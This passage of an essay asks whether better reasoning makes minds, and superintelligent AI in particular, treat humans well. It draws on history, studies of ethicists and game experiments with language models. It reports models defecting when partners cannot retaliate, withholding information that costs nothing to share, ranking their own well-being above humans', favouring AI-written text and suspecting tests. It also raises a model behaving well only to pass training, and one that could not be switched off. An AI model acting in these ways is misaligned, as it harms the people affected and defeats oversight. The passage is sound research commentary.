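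But he doesn't expect reflection to leave humans in charge. He thinks keeping most of the future under human control would be a mistake, and he regards the gradual disempowerment of biological humans as inevitable and not necessarily bad. In the future he hopes for, the residents might well keep their homes, but they probably wouldn't be the ones deciding that.

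## Do better reasoners treat others better?

If reasoning well leads minds to care about others, we should see some sign of it in minds that already exist. Nobody has tested a superintelligence, but researchers have compared people who reason well with people who reason less well, professional ethicists with other people, and language models set to think for longer with models set to think for less time.

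### The Valladolid debate

In the sixteenth century, Spaniards debated whether the Indigenous Americans they were conquering could reason, and how to treat them if they could. Some colonists claimed these people were little better than animals and fit only to serve. In the bull *Sublimis Deus* (1537), Pope Paul III replied that they were truly human and able to understand the Christian faith, and that nobody should take their freedom or property, even if they weren't Christians. He separately threatened to excommunicate anyone who enslaved them, but withdrew the threat a year later under pressure from Charles V, who ruled Spain.

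In 1550 Emperor Charles V ordered a halt to new conquests in the Americas and summoned theologians and lawyers to Valladolid to consider whether wars of conquest there were just. The scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, drawing on Aristotle, argued that Indigenous Americans were natural slaves who reasoned too poorly to govern themselves. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas, who had spent decades in the Americas, answered that they had cities, laws and arts, and reasoned as well as anyone. The judges met again in 1551, but historians have found no collective verdict.

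Paul's reasoning was close to the argument from general reasoning. He held that these people could understand what Europeans understood, so Europeans must not treat them as beasts. The Church officially accepted this, but the conquest continued. Spanish forces captured the last Inca stronghold in 1572, and a year later Philip II's ordinances replaced the word "conquest" with "pacification".

This counts mainly against the motivation and weight premises, since a colonist could accept that his workers could reason and still go on profiting from them. But few empires have asked whether they had a right to conquer anyone. Las Casas had also once suggested bringing enslaved Africans to the Americas to spare the Indigenous people, and later realized that enslaving Africans was just as wrong. Reflection widened his concern for others, though he already had plenty of it.

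### Ethics professors

If moral reasoning improves conduct, people who do it professionally should behave better than the rest of us. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*. They asked about eight matters, including voting, eating meat, giving to charity, donating blood and organs, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. They could also check behaviour directly on some of these.

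The ethicists held somewhat stricter views. Sixty per cent of them said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the professors in other departments. But when Schwitzgebel and Rust asked whether they had eaten meat at their last evening meal, the three groups didn't differ significantly. The ethicists didn't behave significantly better on any of the eight issues. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, a review of all their research, Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude that ethicists behave, on average, just like comparable professors in other fields.

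*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (2013) presents this as a challenge to the idea that intellectual reasoning has much power over moral behaviour. The challenge is fair but limited. Professors of chemistry are also good reasoners, so the comparison shows what studying ethics adds to an already clever person, not what cleverness adds. Most of the issues were also fairly minor, and someone who neglects her emails might still refuse to do serious harm.

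The answers about meat are the most relevant to a superintelligence. Thinking about ethics may have led some professors to conclude that animals matter more than most people suppose, but people who already care about animals may also be more likely to study ethics. Either way, the ethicists' stricter views had no detectable effect on whether they ate meat at dinner.

### When cooperation pays

Intelligent people do cooperate more in some experiments. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, formed groups of people who differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar, and had them play games together repeatedly. One such game is the prisoner's dilemma, which poses the problem Gauthier discussed. Each player gains by cheating, but if both cheat, both do worse than if they had cooperated. Higher intelligence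 greatly increased cooperation in the long run.

The effect was strong when players had to weigh a short-run gain against a long-run loss. This suggests that the more intelligent players were better at seeing that cheating would hurt them later. Their motive would then be self-interest rather than regard for others, like that of Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest because it is good for business.

A follow-up experiment is more worrying. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about one another's intelligence (*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*). This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players trusted partners less when they knew those partners were less able. In another game, two players gain by coordinating but prefer different outcomes. When the outcomes weren't very unequal, the more intelligent players tried to force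 the one they preferred. All the players were human, and they differed far less from one another than any of them would from a superintelligence.

### Models that think before they answer

Researchers can study reasoning more directly in language models, by comparing a model that answers at once with a related model that works through the problem first. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) makes this comparison for four families of models.

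In their public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and decide whether to keep them or put them into a common pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points. But each player gets back only 50 of the 100 points she puts in, so whatever the others do, she earns more by keeping hers. Li and Shirado also used the dictator game, in which one player has 100 points, a partner has none, and the first player decides how many to give the partner. They ran each game 100 times with each model.

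| Without and with extended reasoning | Contributed to the pot | Average gift to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% and 20% | 50 and 42 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% and 2% | 47 and 30 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% and 0% | 49 and 28 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99% and 93% | 41 and 32 points |

Related models can differ in ways other than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o with and without written reasoning. It contributed 96 per cent of the time without it, but only 33 per cent when it reasoned in fifteen steps.

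A player might keep her points in the public goods game because she expects the others to keep theirs. The dictator game rules this out, since the partner makes no decision, and every reasoning model still gave less. This seems to count against the hope that more thought leads to more kindness, though the models may have treated the game as a textbook problem whose correct answer is to keep the money. In one trial, the last step GPT-4o wrote out was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although nobody had told it to maximise its own points.

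Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found something similar in a longer public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round, and could join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design had contributed about 18 tokens on average. Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't use extended reasoning, contributed almost 19, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed about 5. But more reasoning didn't always reduce contributions. OpenAI's o3-mini has three levels of reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest to 12.6 at the highest, though contributions at the highest level varied a great deal.

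### Have newer models changed?

Results from 2026 cast doubt on the simple claim that reasoning makes models selfish. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. Among older models without extended reasoning, average cooperation ranged from 43 per cent for GPT-4o to 57 per cent for Claude 3.5. Three newer reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated between 52 and 57 per cent of the time. Their behaviour depended heavily on how the opponent played: they cooperated 91 per cent of the time with a generous opponent and 18 per cent with an exploitative one.

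De Melo and colleagues also tried a game in which cooperating is always best for the player herself. The newer models cooperated every time, but the older ones only about 60 per cent of the time. So the older models didn't understand these games very well, and some of the generosity researchers saw in GPT-4o may have been a habit of choosing the friendly-sounding option.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games. The models were about equally good at coordinating and thinking strategically, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The strongest models played only against fixed strategies while the smaller ones also played each other, but the difference is too big for that to explain. In first rounds, before any opponent had acted,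 GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 cooperated every time.

How often models cooperated varied more with the company that trained them than with their size or reasoning ability. Extended thinking made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without it and 39.3 per cent with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 28.5 to 26.5 per cent. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated 37 per cent of the time, slightly more than V3's 31 per cent. R1 had never cooperated in Li and Shirado's public goods game or their prisoner's dilemma, so some of the apparent change between 2025 and 2026 must come from differences between the games. Li and Shirado's comparison used a single round, while most of Affonso's games were repeated, and repetition gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

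The last round matters most for the people in the valley, because by then the other player can't retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in round nine of ten and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten, whereas people typically do so 10 to 20 per cent of the time. De Melo and colleagues found a similar split when the opponent had been generous throughout, with Claude 4.6 always cooperating in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defecting. All these models reason well and understand the game, but they treat a partner who can no longer retaliate in opposite ways. We would expect this if a model's regard for others depends on how its developers trained it rather than on how well it reasons.

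### Helping when it costs nothing

A defender of the argument might object that these games put kindness in conflict with winning. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that conflict. Ten copies of the same model each held information that the others needed to finish their tasks. A copy lost nothing by sending it, and the researchers instructed every copy to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

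OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 per cent of what perfect cooperation would have produced, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved 79. Across eight models, general ability had almost no relation to performance. To find out why o3 did so badly, the researchers automated one half of its job at a time. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it was able to ask for information and finish tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15 per cent, because it withheld information that it could have shared without losing anything.

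This is a problem for the view that recognising a fellow reasoner leads to respect. Two copies of the same model are as alike as reasoners can be, yet they failed to help each other even when they had nothing to lose by helping. But o3's successors may behave differently, and a small bonus for sharing information improved the models that had been withholding it.

### Do models' values become more alike?

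Moral convergence predicts that abler minds will agree more about what matters. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They assumed that a model assigns each outcome an average value μ, with some random variation σ around it. The probability that it prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

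P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ turns the gap between the two values into a probability. If the expression in brackets is 0, the model picks x half the time, and if it is 1, the model picks x about 84 per cent of the time.

This formula fitted the larger models better, because their preferences were more consistent. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. The larger models' values were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train these models on much of the same text. If so, the similarity is weak evidence of moral convergence.

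The models also didn't converge on equal respect for every person. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. GPT-4o treated roughly ten American lives as worth one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some humans. More encouragingly, larger models were generally more opposed to AIs gaining power by force.

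The exchange rates are less reliable than they look. To calculate them, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the value of N lives grows like a ln N + b, so going from one life to ten adds as much value as going from ten to a hundred. A modest difference in how highly a model ranks two outcomes therefore becomes a tenfold difference in lives. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues had five other models make similar choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of the models' values stayed the same, but the exchange rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A rate of ten lives to one could become 25 to one, or four to one, because the model was writing for a different audience.

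It is also unclear how much these preferences affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared 8,400 pairs of work samples. In each pair, one sample was linked to an outcome the model ranked high and the other to one it ranked low. Models didn't do better work for the outcomes they ranked higher. A human volunteer who cared about saving lives would probably try harder when lives depended on it.

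*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that making a language model ten times as large brings its moral judgements about 21 per cent closer to people's. At that rate, a model a thousand times as large would still be about half as far from people's judgements as the original. The improvement could also mean only that larger models are better at reproducing human opinion.

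### Do models favour other AIs?

Being general reasoners wouldn't help humans much if AIs felt fellowship mainly with one another. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2024) showed language models two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model. The models tended to choose the option with the AI-written description. Laurito and colleagues warn that AIs that make economic decisions could discriminate against humans in general.

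Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed nearly 22,000 of these choices. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 per cent of the time, while human judges did so 36 per cent of the time. But the models showed no detectable extra preference for their own writing, since the estimated effect was about two percentage points and could be chance.

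So the models seem to prefer a style of writing rather than a kind of being. They were choosing between products, and could have had the same preference without knowing who wrote what. That preference might still hurt the people in the valley. If they wrote their own petition against the dam and the construction company had a chatbot write its reply, a machine with this preference could find the company more persuasive.

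### A test without moral training

None of these experiments on models can settle whether reasoning leads to regard for humans. The models learned from human writing, which contains both sermons on generosity and textbooks explaining why a rational player defects. Developers then trained them further, and the experiments with insecure code showed that a little extra training can change a model's whole attitude to people. The points are also worth nothing to a model outside the games, so how it divides 100 of them is weak evidence of whether a superintelligence would give up a tenth of its computing power for a century to spare the valley.

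The models may also know they are in an experiment. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) reports that models sometimes say they suspect a test, especially when researchers can read their full reasoning. That reasoning can leave out what affected their choice, so a model's explanation of why it cooperated can't replace observing its behavior.

De Melo and colleagues suggest varying how long a single model thinks while keeping everything else the same. That would isolate the effect of extra thought, but the model's values would still come from us. People on online forums have proposed a more radical experiment in which models are made better at reasoning without any moral training data, to see whether regard for humans appears. The proposals are only outlines, but such an experiment would need roughly these steps.

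1. Train models on subjects such as mathematics, physics and programming, leaving out anything about how people ought to treat one another.
2. Build versions that differ in reasoning ability, and give each version one of several unrelated goals.
3. Teach them facts about humans, including that humans can reason about any subject, without telling them that humans matter.
4. Give them chances to reach their goals by harming humans who can't retaliate, and measure how much they will give up to avoid it.

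If the argument from general reasoning is right, the more capable versions should give up more to spare people, whatever their goals. They should only get better at reaching their goals if reasoning just helps a mind get what it already wants. One of the forum proposals is to measure whether more capable models reach the same ethical conclusions. Even if they do, that would support only the recognition premise.

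Removing morality from the data would be very hard. Words such as "promise", "theft" and "murder" already carry moral judgements, and it is hard to explain what a court or a hospital does without them. If the model still showed regard for humans, sceptics would suspect that some moral text had slipped through. A model as clever as a person might also behave well only to get through its training, as one participant in the forum discussions pointed out, so researchers would have to convince it that nobody was watching.

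If the models showed no regard for people, defenders of the argument from general reasoning could say that the models weren't yet clever enough. Deutsch could add that a machine with a goal fixed by its training isn't a general reasoner, and Korsgaard could say that it had never considered whether its goal gave it a reason to act. Researchers could respond by repeating the experiment with a much more capable machine that was free to question its goals. But they would then be deliberately building something close to a superintelligence without teaching it that people matter, and if the argument is wrong, they might not be able to switch it off.
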